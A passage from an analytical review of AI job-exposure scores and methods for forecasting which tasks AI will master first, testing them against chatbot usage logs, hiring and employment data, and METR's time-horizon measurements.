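Many of the features reflected the AI methods of the time. Webb wrote that a software company might have enough recorded conversations to train an algorithm for customer support, but would need new training data as soon as it released a new product. That was true of the systems he had in mind, but a company that uses a language model can give it the new product's manual. When one general model can do thousands of tasks, the number of recorded examples of each task is no longer a good guide to which task AI will be able to do next.

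Mouchel and colleagues therefore want researchers to revalidate exposure scores regularly. But according to *AI Exposure Scores*, policy research still relies on scores from 2023, while newer methods remain largely within the research community.

Averaging over an occupation hid large differences in difficulty among its tasks. Reporters write up company earnings and also persuade frightened people to talk, but they have one probability of automation, 0.11. Mathematicians have 0.047 and mathematical technicians 0.99, and solving olympiad problems is part of neither job. Scoring tasks separately didn't correct the predicted order, though it should avoid the averaging problem. Paul Duckworth and colleagues had 156 experts rate individual tasks in 2019. According to Epoch AI, the tasks rated most automatable included adjusting fabrics during garment production and judging the quality of logs,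 while teaching an online course was among the least. The scores were close to older measures of how routine a job is. Experts who think manual work is easy for machines will rate it that way whether they are scoring tasks or occupations.

The most persistent error was judging how hard a task would be for machines by how hard it is for people. When the 2022 survey asked AI researchers which occupations would be hardest to automate, their answers included philosopher, AI researcher, nurse and chief executive. Original mathematics looked likely to arrive late because few people can do it, while cleaning a room looked easier to automate because nearly anyone can do it.

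The nine O\*NET ratings built this assumption into Frey and Osborne's model. O\*NET's dexterity scale is designed to distinguish between human jobs, so it leaves out the dexterity that people share. A cleaner needs only modest dexterity on that scale, and the classifier treated a modest rating as a small obstacle. But picking up a sock from behind a chair requires most of the dexterity that robots still lacked in 2025.

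## Testing the scores against AI use, hiring and employment

Finding an arrival date for every task is slow, so most published checks of exposure scores use existing records, such as what people ask chatbots to do, which jobs employers advertise, and how many people work in each occupation. These records can cover hundreds of occupations, far more than nine tasks or 32 milestones. But changes in AI use, hiring and employment come after a capability arrives, and sometimes they never happen.

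Logs of AI use come closest to measuring capability, because a good answer from a chatbot shows that the chatbot can do the task at least once. Job postings and employment are less direct evidence of capability.

### Claude use and the feasibility ratings

In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) grouped the use of Anthropic's Claude by Eloundou and colleagues' feasibility rating for each task. Tasks rated fully feasible for a language model alone made up 68% of use, and tasks rated infeasible made up 3%. The strength of this evidence depends on how many tasks received each rating. If the raters had called 97% of all tasks feasible, people picking tasks at random would have produced a similar result.

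| Rating | Share of Claude use | Share of tasks, human ratings | Share of tasks, GPT-4 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible for the model alone | 68% | 15% | 14% |
| Feasible with extra software | 29% | 32% | 42% |
| Infeasible | 3% | 53% | 44% |

The last column is probably the right comparison, because Steele and Cruz put the infeasible share of tasks in this analysis at about 44%. On that basis, the fully feasible tasks' share of use is nearly five times their share of tasks, and the infeasible tasks' share of use is about a fifteenth of theirs. The average fully feasible task therefore attracts about 70 times as much use as the average infeasible task.

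That is a strong association, but these shares count each task once, no matter how often people do it. Part of the gap may exist because feasible tasks, such as drafting emails, are also common. Use is also very concentrated. Steele and Cruz analysed a week of Claude queries from August 2025, in which the 643 most-used tasks averaged 1,829 queries each and 85% of tasks had none. A few popular tasks could therefore account for most of the 68%.

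A task with no queries may still be feasible. The raters thought a language model could speed up authorising drug refills, and Anthropic's economists agree, but the economists have never seen Claude used for it. Legal limits, missing software or the need for a human check can keep a task out of the logs. Based on the ratings, AI could help with 94% of the work in computing and mathematics, but Claude use covered only 33%. The logs can't show how much of that gap comes from slow adoption and how much from overly generous ratings.

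Massenkoff and McCrory also built a measure of "observed exposure" from these data. It can't be used to check the ratings, because it counts a task only if Eloundou and colleagues rated it feasible.

### Copilot use

Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, used a separate set of logs. They took about 100,000 randomly chosen conversations that Americans had with Microsoft's Bing Copilot between January and September 2024, and had a language model match each one to O\*NET's 332 mid-level work activities. It did this separately for what the user wanted and for what Copilot did. Each occupation's score adds up its activities, written j:

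score = Σ_j [f_j ≥ 0.05%] × c_j × s_j × w_j

The bracket equals 1 if the activity makes up at least 0.05% of use, and 0 otherwise. The term c_j is the share of conversations in which Copilot completed the request, and s_j is the share in which it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. The weight w_j reflects the activity's importance to the job. The final score averages the user's side and Copilot's side.

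Across occupations, weighted by employment, these scores have a correlation of 0.73 with the ratings from Eloundou and colleagues, so the two share about half their variance. Copilot was more relevant to proofreaders and software developers than the ratings implied, and these were among the largest discrepancies. Proofreaders had ranked near the bottom on patent overlap.

As with the Felten scores, much of that correlation may reflect the simple rule that AI reaches screen-based work before manual work, since Copilot was a text chatbot and roofers score close to zero. The correlation among office jobs alone would be more useful to a forecaster.

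### Seven measures compared

Steele and Cruz built their own measure from the week of Claude queries and from ChatGPT use at work between May and July 2025, then compared it with six others. Frey and Osborne's scores, the suitability scores and Webb's patent scores were barely related to the measures based on recent use. The Felten and Eloundou scores were somewhat more closely related. The two most closely correlated measures were Steele and Cruz's and Massenkoff and McCrory's, at 0.89, but both rely on Claude logs from the second half of 2025.

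Steele and Cruz's measure also includes guesses about what AI can do. They assumed that AI could do 80% of most tasks in the most-used group, and 5% of any task that nobody had used Claude for. For ChatGPT, they had figures for only 41 broad activities, such as "thinking creatively".

On this measure, jobs that centre on helping people are the most exposed of six broad types. In many of the queries behind this result, people asked for lesson plans or for explanations to use in coaching and advising. A teacher who gets a lesson plan from Claude still has to teach the lesson, and people rarely used either chatbot for negotiating, caring for others or managing a team. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears against Frey and Osborne's view that social intelligence would hold automation back.

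### Job postings from 2010 to 2018

The most careful study of hiring predates ChatGPT. Autor, Daron Acemoglu, Jonathon Hazell and Pascual Restrepo used nearly all US online job postings from 2010 to 2018. They grouped the postings into establishments, meaning one firm's jobs in one local labour market, and used three scores in turn to calculate each establishment's exposure from the occupations it was recruiting for in 2010–12. They left out the sectors that mainly sell AI and measured how postings had changed by 2016–18.

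The table shows the change associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure, roughly the difference between mining and finance. The ranges cover estimates with different controls, such as comparing only establishments in the same industry or firm.

| Score | Vacancies asking for AI skills | All other vacancies |
|---|---|---|
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | +9% to +17% | −16% to −4% |
| Webb | 0% to +7% | −18% to +2% |
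| Suitability for machine learning | −3% to +4% | −3% to +7% |

The Felten scores were the most robust, as the only ones for which neither result changed direction when the controls changed. Even so, they explained only about 2.6% of the variation in AI vacancy growth. The team converted the hiring result into an estimated 7.2% fall in employment, but the margin of error included no change. The team found no effect on employment or wages across whole occupations or industries.

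The study shows that the Felten scores identified workplaces where firms were about to hire people to build or run AI systems, which is different from identifying tasks that AI could already do. The team also expected the suitability scores to do worse over such a short period, because they are meant to predict changes further in the future. A score can do poorly in this kind of test because the changes it predicts haven't happened yet.

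More recent hiring data are harder to interpret. Massenkoff and McCrory found that after ChatGPT's release, people aged 22 to 25 were about 14% less likely than in 2022 to start a job in a highly exposed occupation. The result is barely statistically significant, and older workers saw no such fall. Steele and Cruz cite a study in which Lambert and Schindler argue that remote work is a better explanation, because it makes junior staff more expensive to train. In that study, the jobs people can do remotely were largely the jobs generative AI can do (a correlation of 0.7), so the two explanations are difficult to separate.

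### Employment from 2019 to 2024

In *Rethinking Automation Risk*, Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) checked Frey and Osborne's probabilities against what happened to employment. They used 70 occupations from the two extremes of the Copilot scores, so their sample leaves out occupations with mid-range scores.

| Frey and Osborne's risk group | Occupations | Average change in employment | Median change | Share that shrank |
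|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (0.70 or more) | 36 | −3% | −3.5% | 58% |
| Moderate (0.30 to 0.70) | 18 | −6% | −7.5% | 61% |
| Low (below 0.30) | 16 | +8% | +0.5% | 50% |

Low-risk occupations had the best average employment change, as the 2013 paper would suggest, but a few unusual jobs account for much of the difference. Employment of prosthodontists, who fit artificial teeth, grew by 55% and that of firefighters' supervisors by 35%, while the median low-risk occupation hardly grew. In the high-risk group, employment of fashion and other models rose by 131%. Without them, the group's average would be about −6%, the same as for moderate risk. The averages are also unweighted, so a tiny occupation counts as much as customer service. Frey and Osborne can fairly count telemarketers (probability 0.99, employment down 51%) and switchboard operators (0.96, down 47%) as successful predictions.

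The pandemic is the biggest problem with the comparison. Employment in the occupations with the lowest Copilot scores, most of them manual, fell by 9.5% in 2020, compared with 4.2% in those with the highest. By 2024, the low-scoring group was still about 1% below its 2019 level, while the high-scoring group was 4% above it. The two groups may have recovered differently from lockdowns, so these figures don't show that AI use creates jobs. ChatGPT also came out more than halfway through the period. Wages are no more helpful, since they rose by more than 20% in all three risk groups while inflation was high.

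Five of these occupations correspond to tasks with dated arrivals, and their job losses tracked the order of arrival poorly. Between 2019 and 2024, employment fell by 6% among journalists, 9% among translators, 7% among customer service staff, 16% among mathematicians and 8% among maids and cleaners. If employment fell most where AI capabilities arrived first, journalists would have had the largest decline and cleaners the smallest, since no robot could clean an unfamiliar home. Ranking the five by job losses puts only three of the ten pairs in the order the capabilities arrived.

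### Objections to these tests

People tend to give a chatbot tasks it already does well, so usage logs are a biased sample. In the Copilot data, how often people used it for an activity had a correlation of 0.64 with how much of the work it could handle. This bias matters little for dating a capability's arrival, because if a log shows AI doing a task well in March 2024, the capability had arrived by then. But it misleads researchers if they treat a missing task as impossible for AI, or a high success rate as general ability. In figures that Broady and colleagues reproduce, Copilot's completion rate is 0.99 for the activities of dredge operators and 0.86 for those of writers, even though Copilot can't operate a dredge. The few people who raised such activities presumably wanted information, which Copilot gave them.

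A second complaint is that each platform attracts different users. Tomlinson and colleagues note that Claude's users do more coding and mathematics and ChatGPT's more writing. Their 0.05% threshold partly corrects for this, because every activity above it counts as covered, however common it is. It doesn't help with work that people do in specialist legal or medical software, which none of these logs include. Changes in who uses a platform can also look like new capabilities. Over the nine months of Copilot data, the number of goals that made up three-quarters of use rose from 20 to 28. Tomlinson and colleagues think new users probably explain this, because another analysis found that individual users were narrowing their range of tasks.

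The most important objection for forecasting is that the Eloundou ratings came from GPT-4 itself and from people who already knew what such models could do. Later use of similar models for highly rated tasks therefore confirmed a description more than a forecast. The ratings did include one real prediction, that developers would build software to make a further group of tasks feasible. Those tasks made up 42% of all tasks by GPT-4's ratings and 29% of Claude use, so people had taken them up, though less than their share of tasks would suggest. The Felten scores are better evidence that forecasting is possible because they predate ChatGPT.

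Finally, jobs can grow while machines take over their tasks. Tomlinson and colleagues give the example of cash machines, which automated a core task of bank tellers. Branches became cheaper to run, banks opened more of them, and the number of tellers rose. One response is to study changes within jobs instead of counting jobs. Autor and colleagues compared the skills that employers listed in 2010 and 2018. On all three scores, more exposed establishments dropped more of the skills they used to ask for and added more new ones, although the result for new skills disappeared in comparisons within the same firm. Skill lists can be used to detect changes that don't affect headcounts, but they show what employers want from people, which can change for reasons unrelated to AI.

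### Outcomes that could test an order

Testing a predicted order requires a separate date for each task. Employment and wage figures don't provide this because they cover whole occupations. Job postings can describe skills, but their dates show when a firm decided to recruit, not when AI became able to do a task. Usage logs do record tasks and dates, but an early date may only mean that many people wanted help with that task.

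The remedy is to have someone try every task on the list, including those that look hopeless, and judge the results by a standard set in advance. The scores must also predate the results. The list needs enough tasks of the same general kind, such as office work, to test whether the scores add anything to the rule about screens.

Researchers could run such a test with existing materials. They would fix several scores today, draw a sample of tasks that no current system can do, and test each major new model on the whole sample. The tasks that GPT-4 rated as infeasible in 2023, minus those that AI can now do, would be a good starting point. The Eloundou rubric doesn't rank these tasks, so any score that ranked them better than chance would add information.

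## Choosing features that reflect how AI systems are trained

The older scores were wrong partly because they were based on the assumption that work people find hard is also hard for machines. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec proposed something close to the opposite rule, now called Moravec's paradox. He observed that computers could fairly easily play checkers or pass intelligence tests at an adult's level, but could barely match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. By this rule, AI should be able to do olympiad mathematics before house cleaning, which has been correct so far.

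### Moravec's paradox as a theory of order

*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) develops the evolutionary explanation for the paradox. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, while storing the strengths of a brain's connections would take about 100 terabytes. Evolution therefore can't have written skills directly into the brain, and must have shaped how the brain learns. Leading AI systems already train with more computing power and far more data than a brain gets by age 30. Erdil concludes that where people still do better, the brain must have a better way of learning.

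He expects this advantage to be largest for skills that are both very old and important for survival, such as seeing and moving. Abstract reasoning is too recent for evolution to have improved it much. AI capabilities should therefore arrive first in tasks that evolution did little to prepare people for, especially those with much more training data than a person encounters in a lifetime.

A forecaster can't measure evolutionary pressure, but Erdil suggests using the gap between the median person and the best people after equal training as a proxy. Almost everyone learns to walk about equally well, whereas one mathematician may be ten times as productive as another. Erdil takes the small gap in walking as a sign that evolution has already developed most of the ability, though people take it as a sign that walking is easy.

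Erdil's early group includes the abstract parts of mathematics and research, software engineering, novels, music and digital art. It also includes the parts of senior management that people can do remotely, though he expects AI to assist managers more than replace them. Car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons come later. His grouping differs from the rule that screen-based work comes first, because he does not count teaching or pharmacy as late just because people do them in person.

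The olympiad gold medals came seven months after he wrote, as his theory would predict. But when he wrote, AI had already won an art prize, written working code and reached silver-medal standard, so much of his early group described progress already under way.

*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* objects that nobody has tested the paradox. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. AI researchers find these tasks uninteresting. They work on tasks that people can do and machines can't, or that machines can do much better than people, and these are the tasks that fit the paradox.

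A made-up example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose there are 400 tasks, with 100 in each of the four combinations of easy or hard for humans and easy or hard for machines. The correlation between human and machine difficulty is then zero. If researchers discuss all 200 tasks that fit the paradox but only 20 of the others, the correlation among the tasks they discuss is −0.82.

The essay also questions whether reasoning is a separate, recent skill, since reasoning about the real world relies on common sense, which is supposed to be hard for machines. It cautions against assuming that advances in robotics are far off, because computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until it improved abruptly around 2012.

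To settle the dispute, researchers would need a sample of tasks that the AI field did not choose, such as randomly selected O\*NET task statements. They would measure how much people's performance varies after equal practice, have engineers put similar effort into every task, and record what it took to reach a fixed standard. If selection alone explains the paradox, the negative correlation should disappear in this sample.

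Even a clear result would not show that evolution is the reason. Robots also lack training data, because nobody has recorded billions of examples of hands doing housework, so a shortage of data predicts just as well that house cleaning will arrive late. The two explanations make different predictions about evolutionarily old skills with plentiful data, such as recognising objects in photographs. Evolution alone would predict that object recognition arrives late, but machines improved at it years before they could write a decent essay. Erdil's theory can allow for this because it also counts data, but that leaves little independent evidence for its evolutionary half.

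### What a system needs in order to practise

*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* gives a simpler reason why AI reasons better in chess than in law. A chess program can play millions of games and learn the result of each, but nobody can grade millions of legal arguments quickly and accurately. This explanation doesn't rely on biology, and it suggests features that a forecaster can rate directly, such as how quickly and accurately attempts at a task can be graded.

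One such feature is a large supply of examples. Language models start by learning to predict existing text, so they do well at work that people have published in large amounts. Erdil cites GitHub, where programmers share code, as a reason to expect software engineering capabilities to arrive early.

More examples also appear as people and machines do the work. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, build an economic model around this loop. Let K_i be what one unit of machinery produces at task i, L what one worker produces, r the cost of the machinery and w the wage. Firms automate the task when the machine's cost per unit of output is lower:

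r / K_i < w / L

Each time someone does the task, they generate data that raises K_i and may also help with similar tasks. A "core" of tasks that share a lot of data can then be automated quickly, while a "periphery" is automated later, once useful data spills over from other tasks. A task's place in the order therefore depends partly on which tasks share data with it, and none of the scores discussed so far accounts for this. However, the model concerns when machines become cheaper than people, so it predicts when AI will be used for a task more directly than when AI will be able to do it.

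A second feature is cheap checking. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei points out that a sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check. A new diet is the reverse, since anyone can propose one but testing it takes years. He argues that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and lists five properties that help:

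- People agree on what a good answer is.
- Checking an answer takes seconds.
- Many answers can go through the check at once.
- The check tracks real quality closely.
- It can rank answers, as well as pass or fail them.

These properties can change. Writing an answer key or a good set of software tests for a task makes it easier to check, which moves it earlier in the order.

Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed. But he also notes that benchmarks rarely become popular unless they are easy to check. His evidence therefore has the same weakness as the evidence for Moravec's paradox, because the sample includes few hard-to-check tasks.

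A third useful feature is whether developers can simulate a task's setting on a computer, because checking is of limited use if a system can't try again. In a post that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called verifiability the most predictive feature of a task and described it as how far an AI can "practice". Practice requires a setting that lets the system start again, make many attempts and receive an automatic reward. Anyone can see whether a room is clean, but someone has to mess it up again before a robot's next attempt. A program's tests can run thousands of times in the meantime.

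The fourth feature is frequent feedback. Suppose a system solves a problem once in 100 attempts and is rewarded only at the end of each attempt. In 100 attempts, it has a 63% chance of at least one success to learn from (1 − 0.99^100). If it succeeds once in a million attempts, the chance is about 0.01%, and it will probably learn nothing. Feedback on each step helps, as does starting with a model that is already fairly good. A capability can therefore arrive late even when its results are easy to check. For example, multiplying the proposed prime factors of a huge number instantly shows whether they are correct, but a wrong guess gives almost no information about the right one.

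People also have to specify what they want, which automatic checking can't do for them. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models work as a series of decisions, some of them new enough that a person must specify what to do. In this model, if half the decisions are new, perfect automatic checking cuts human effort per decision from 0.57 to 0.12 units, where one unit is the effort of specifying one decision. The size of this reduction depends on numbers that Liang assumed, but some human effort remains however good the check is.

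### The RL Feasibility Index

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink combine several of these features in their RL (reinforcement learning) Feasibility Index, which rates how easily a developer could build a setting for an AI system to practise a task. A language model reads each O\*NET task together with the job title and assigns the rating.

The rating begins with a gate. A task that needs a body scores zero and goes no further. Any other task gets a score from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions. The index rescales the average of the eight, written S, to run from 0 to 100:

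RL index = 100 × (S − 1) / 9

The table applies this to the clerk's reply about a missing parcel and to a chief executive's letter explaining a failed merger to shareholders. The scores in the last two columns are invented for illustration.

| Dimension | What earns a high score | Average, tasks past the gate | Parcel reply | Merger letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | A program can tell right from wrong | 5.2 | 6 | 2 |
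| Simulability | A digital copy of the setting is cheap | 5.6 | 7 | 2 |
| Observability | The necessary information is in digital form | 5.8 | 7 | 3 |
| Variability | Every case is much the same | 4.4 | 6 | 2 |
| Decision depth | Few decisions depend on earlier ones | 5.4 | 8 | 3 |
| Feedback | Signals are immediate and specific | 5.9 | 6 | 2 |
| Tool access | Text, code or program interfaces are enough | 6.6 | 8 | 8 |
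| Tangible output | Someone can grade the product by itself | 6.6 | 9 | 8 |

The parcel reply averages 7.125 and scores 68. The merger letter averages 3.75 and scores 31, although both tasks consist of writing a letter.

As with the suitability scores, averaging can hide an obstacle. If nobody could check the parcel reply and its verification score fell from 6 to 1, its index would drop only from 68 to 61. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink defend equal weights by arguing that a task someone can check but not simulate is no more trainable than one they can simulate but not check. That sounds like a reason to use the lowest of the eight scores instead of the average. The index also doesn't score whether examples are plentiful, because the rubric assumes the learner already has broad knowledge from earlier training.

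Across whole occupations, the index has a correlation of 0.91 with the beta scores that Eloundou and colleagues derived from GPT-4's labels. Much of this agreement comes from physical work. Among tasks that pass the gate, the correlation falls to 0.38, and the correlation with the human labels is −0.10. The index therefore orders screen-based work, which the rule about screens can't rank, substantially differently from these labels.

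Power plant operators, gas plant operators and railroad conductors rise because, although their work involves little text, instruments show the results immediately and each decision has a limited set of options. Chief executives and musicians fall because people disagree about what counts as success and the setting is hard to simulate. Microbiologists fall partly because their laboratory tasks fail the gate. The plant operators' scores may be too high, because a practice setting built from ordinary shifts could leave out the rare emergencies that operators are partly there to handle.

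The index is an untested forecast. Its creators suggest comparing it with the adoption of automation, but adoption depends on cost and regulation as well as capability. A better test would be the one proposed earlier for exposure scores, limited to tasks that pass the gate. If the index is right, models should be able to manage a simulated shift at a gas plant before they can write a strategy that experienced executives would accept.

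Such a test should compare tasks of similar economic value. Otherwise, the index could appear to succeed only because developers had concentrated on the most profitable work.

### Mathematics and code against judgement

Events in 2025 and 2026 mostly support the claim that AI capabilities arrive first on checkable tasks. Training on automatically checked answers became a major new stage of building language models in 2025, according to Karpathy's review of the year, which Willison (2025) quotes. The rapid advances in olympiad mathematics and software repair fit this pattern. Automatic tests can show whether a software repair works.

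Google DeepMind's AlphaProof could practise on a huge number of problems without a human marker because it wrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The gold-medal systems of 2025 wrote their proofs in ordinary language for people to grade, so by then a system could do well without using a formal checker during the exam.

AI has improved more slowly at work that needs judgement. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which suggests that they could not reliably check their own work.

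This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of checkability. Epoch AI's tasks may also be longer than a typical benchmark problem and require more knowledge of the organisation. AI companies also have commercial reasons to concentrate on programming. A cleaner comparison would use tasks of similar length and value that differ mainly in how easily a program can grade them.

### Why fluent writing came early

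Writing is the most obvious exception. No program can reliably judge whether an essay is good, yet language models wrote competent essays before training on checked answers became common.

The reason is that models learned to write in a different way. In the first stage of training, a model predicts the next word in a vast amount of text, and the text supplies the correct answer. This checks each word but not the quality of the whole essay. Developers then asked people to compare the model's answers and trained it to produce the kind they preferred. Writing arrived early mainly because examples were plentiful, though people's preferences also helped.

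Imitation was enough for AI systems to learn to write everyday prose, and Karpathy's post allows for this. In a version reposted by MarketNews, he says that tasks without a good way to check the results must depend on generalisation from other training or on "weaker means like imitation".

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) offer an explanation closer to the checking argument. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, they say that chat, images and short pieces of code caught on early because people can check them in seconds. This is a good explanation of why people adopted these products, but it explains less about how the models learned to write, because developers can't run a user's judgment millions of times like an automatic test. Forecasters should rate checking by users and checking by automatic tests separately, using the first to predict adoption and the second to predict when a capability will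 arrive.

Angry Birds is an exception in the other direction. The game keeps score automatically and anyone can restart it, yet the milestone was still unmet in 2023, probably for lack of serious attempts. A task's features can show that training would be easy, but not whether anyone will do it.

The RL Feasibility Index would have failed to predict AI's writing ability in 2022. Counting only the tasks that pass its gate, the index gives writers, authors and editors low scores relative to their exposure to language models. This miss may not count against the index, since it is about gains from reinforcement learning and models learned to write mainly by other means. But the same defense could excuse almost any miss, so a forecaster should name the training method before the results come in.

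### When the training method changes

Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that forecasters keep assuming future AI will be a better version of the current kind. Between 2012 and 2019, most successful systems learned from labelled examples, and economists began to describe AI as cheap prediction. Generative AI soon made that description too narrow. In 2016, the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of important AI capabilities that did not include programming, mathematics, or even answering questions.

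Each method made a different feature useful, and each left out some work that a later method reached:

| Main method | What a task needed | Work it left to a later method |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | Steps that a programmer could state | Recognising objects in photographs |
| Learning from labelled examples | Many cases with the right answer attached | Open-ended writing |
| Predicting the next word | A large amount of similar published text | Olympiad-level proofs |
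| Practice with automatic checks | A cheap test of success and many attempts | Not yet clear |

A feature can also become useful again for a new reason. Erdil quotes Frey and Osborne, who wrote in 2013 that computers do relatively well when people can measure success and readily evaluate it. They linked this to programmers writing out rules. Language models don't need programmers to write out the rules for a task, but measurable success now matters because it makes reinforcement learning easier.

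He advises extrapolating from trends for tasks that AI can already do at a basic level, and reasoning about underlying difficulty for tasks it can't do at all. This approach leads him to expect scientific reasoning fairly early, because evolution did little to prepare people for it, whereas Eloundou and colleagues found that tasks requiring scientific skills were less exposed to language models. His method doesn't rely on today's products, but it does depend on knowing which tasks will have enough data, and a new training method could change that.

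### Rating tasks against several stages of AI

Another option is to assess AI in stages rather than as a single technology. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2026) describes four stages: machine learning before generative AI, chatbots, reasoning models, and agents that carry out work on their own. Three language models then rated what AI at each stage could do.

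To make the ratings more precise, they first split 19,281 O\*NET tasks into about 99,000 subtasks, each with a share of the task's time. For each stage, the models estimated A, the percentage of time AI would save, B, the percentage of the task it could complete alone, and C, the percentage on which people would keep an advantage. The score is the average of three numbers:

E = (A + B + 100 − C) / 3

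The table shows one model's ratings, by Claude Haiku 4.5, for preparing a tax return.

| Stage | A: time saved | B: completed alone | C: human advantage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier machine learning | 21.1 | 0 | 80 | 13.7 |
| Chatbots | 37.8 | 0 | 80 | 19.2 |
| Reasoning models | 48.1 | 0 | 20 | 42.7 |
| Agents | 55.1 | 80 | 20 | 71.7 |

In the last stage, Claude judged that an agent could collect the documents, calculate the tax, enter the data and review the return. A person would still talk to the client and authorise the return, which together take 20% of the time.

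A forecaster can turn these ratings into a rough order by finding the stage where each task's rating first reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 50, Claude's rating for the tax return first reaches it in the agent stage, but the average of the three models reaches 51.4 one stage earlier. Across all tasks, 8% score at least 50 in the chatbot stage and 41% in the agent stage. The other 59% don't reach 50 at any stage, so this method puts them in one last group.

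The results also show that a rating for one kind of AI carries over poorly to another. Dominski and colleagues compared their scores with a survey of how many workers in each occupation use generative AI. The scores for the earliest stage had a correlation of −0.01 with use. The *increase* in the score between chatbots and reasoning models had a correlation of 0.77, slightly above the 0.73 for a measure from Eloundou and colleagues. Use is only indirect evidence of capability, but the near-zero correlation is a clear reason not to use pre-2022 ratings to predict what generative AI would be able to do.

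The strong correlation is less impressive as a forecast, because the models did the rating in 2026, when all four stages already existed. The stage descriptions also include much of the answer, such as the statement that agents can't do work that requires physical presence.

The method could still produce a real forecast. Researchers can add a stage by describing it and running the same ratings again, and rating all the tasks with another model costs only about 50 to 150 dollars. They could describe a household robot that handles unfamiliar objects and a system that keeps learning on the job, then publish the ratings before either exists. They would still have to predict which will come first, but that is one judgement instead of thousands about individual tasks.

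## Choosing features that measure how hard a task is

Researchers can measure a task's difficulty and check the measurement against thousands of AI attempts, instead of asking raters what makes a task hard for a machine. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures difficulty by how long the task takes a skilled person. Researchers at Cambridge, Microsoft and elsewhere rate how much of each of 18 abilities a question demands, which directly tests the rubric idea. Both approaches predict AI success on individual tasks.

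### Timing people to predict machines

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes METR's method, which uses 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password, take a second or two, and the longest take up to 30 hours.

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock. The geometric mean of the successful attempts becomes the task's length. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate the length.
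2. Each AI model attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure.
3. The researchers fit a curve to each model's results, with success falling as tasks get longer.
4. They read off the length at which the curve crosses 50%. This is the model's 50% time horizon.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, which simplifies to:

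P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. A β of 0.86 makes the 80% horizon a fifth of the 50% horizon, a typical ratio in METR's data. With that β, the formula gives o3 an 80% chance on a 22-minute task, 50% on a 110-minute task and 22% on an eight-hour task. On seven real eight-hour tasks in machine-learning research, o3 succeeded 40% of the time, so the curve is only a rough guide.

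Overall, length still predicted success well. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of a task's length accounted for about 80% of the variation in the models' average success on it. This is partly because the tasks ranged from one second to 30 hours, a factor of about 100,000, and almost any sensible measure of difficulty would separate tasks that far apart. They also found that different models tended to succeed at the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73. This matters for forecasting because capabilities can arrive in a stable order only if the same tasks are hard for successive systems.

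### From a horizon to an order, and to dates

The forecast is that AI will be able to do shorter tasks before longer ones. This is broadly what happened. GPT-3 solved 65% of the tasks that take people up to 30 seconds and none of the longer ones. The first version of GPT-4, from March 2023, solved 98% of the short tasks and 23% of a varied set that ran from a minute to many hours, but none of the eight-hour research tasks. Two years later, o3 solved 65% of the varied set and 40% of the research tasks.

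Unlike most exposure scores, time horizons can also be used to estimate when capabilities will arrive. Kwa and colleagues first reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A later revision of their paper gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240, but 143 days for models from 2024. In January 2026, METR expanded the task set to 228 tasks and estimated a doubling time of a little over four months for models released since 2023.

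An eight-hour task is 4.4 times as long as o3's horizon, a gap of 2.1 doublings. If the horizon doubles every 207 days, a model should have an even chance of completing such tasks about 440 days after o3, in mid-2026. If it doubles every 143 days, that should take about 300 days. The faster rate makes every predicted date earlier without changing the order.

Raising the required success rate has a similar effect. The models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons and doubled at nearly the same rate. A forecaster who requires 80% success should therefore expect models to complete each task about 16 months later, but in the same order.

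### What else makes a task hard

At the task length where a model succeeds half the time overall (its 50% horizon), it can do some tasks almost every time and others almost never. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. A system's repeated attempts at a task all had the same result 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if length alone determined the odds of success. Something other than length must therefore determine which of two hour-long tasks a system can do.

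The philosopher Toby Ord suggests why length matters at all in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). A system may run a constant risk of a fatal mistake for every minute of human work a task contains, in which case its chance of success would halve with every h minutes:

P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

Under this formula, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. METR's 80% horizons are shorter than that, which makes sense if some tasks carry more risk of failure per minute than others, because the riskier tasks lower the success rate even among short tasks.

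METR looked for the source of the extra risk by scoring its longer tasks on 16 features of "messiness", such as whether the situation is new, the environment changes on its own, or the system has to ration a resource. Several of these features make the work harder to check or practise. Among tasks of the same length, each additional feature lowered the average success rate by about eight percentage points.

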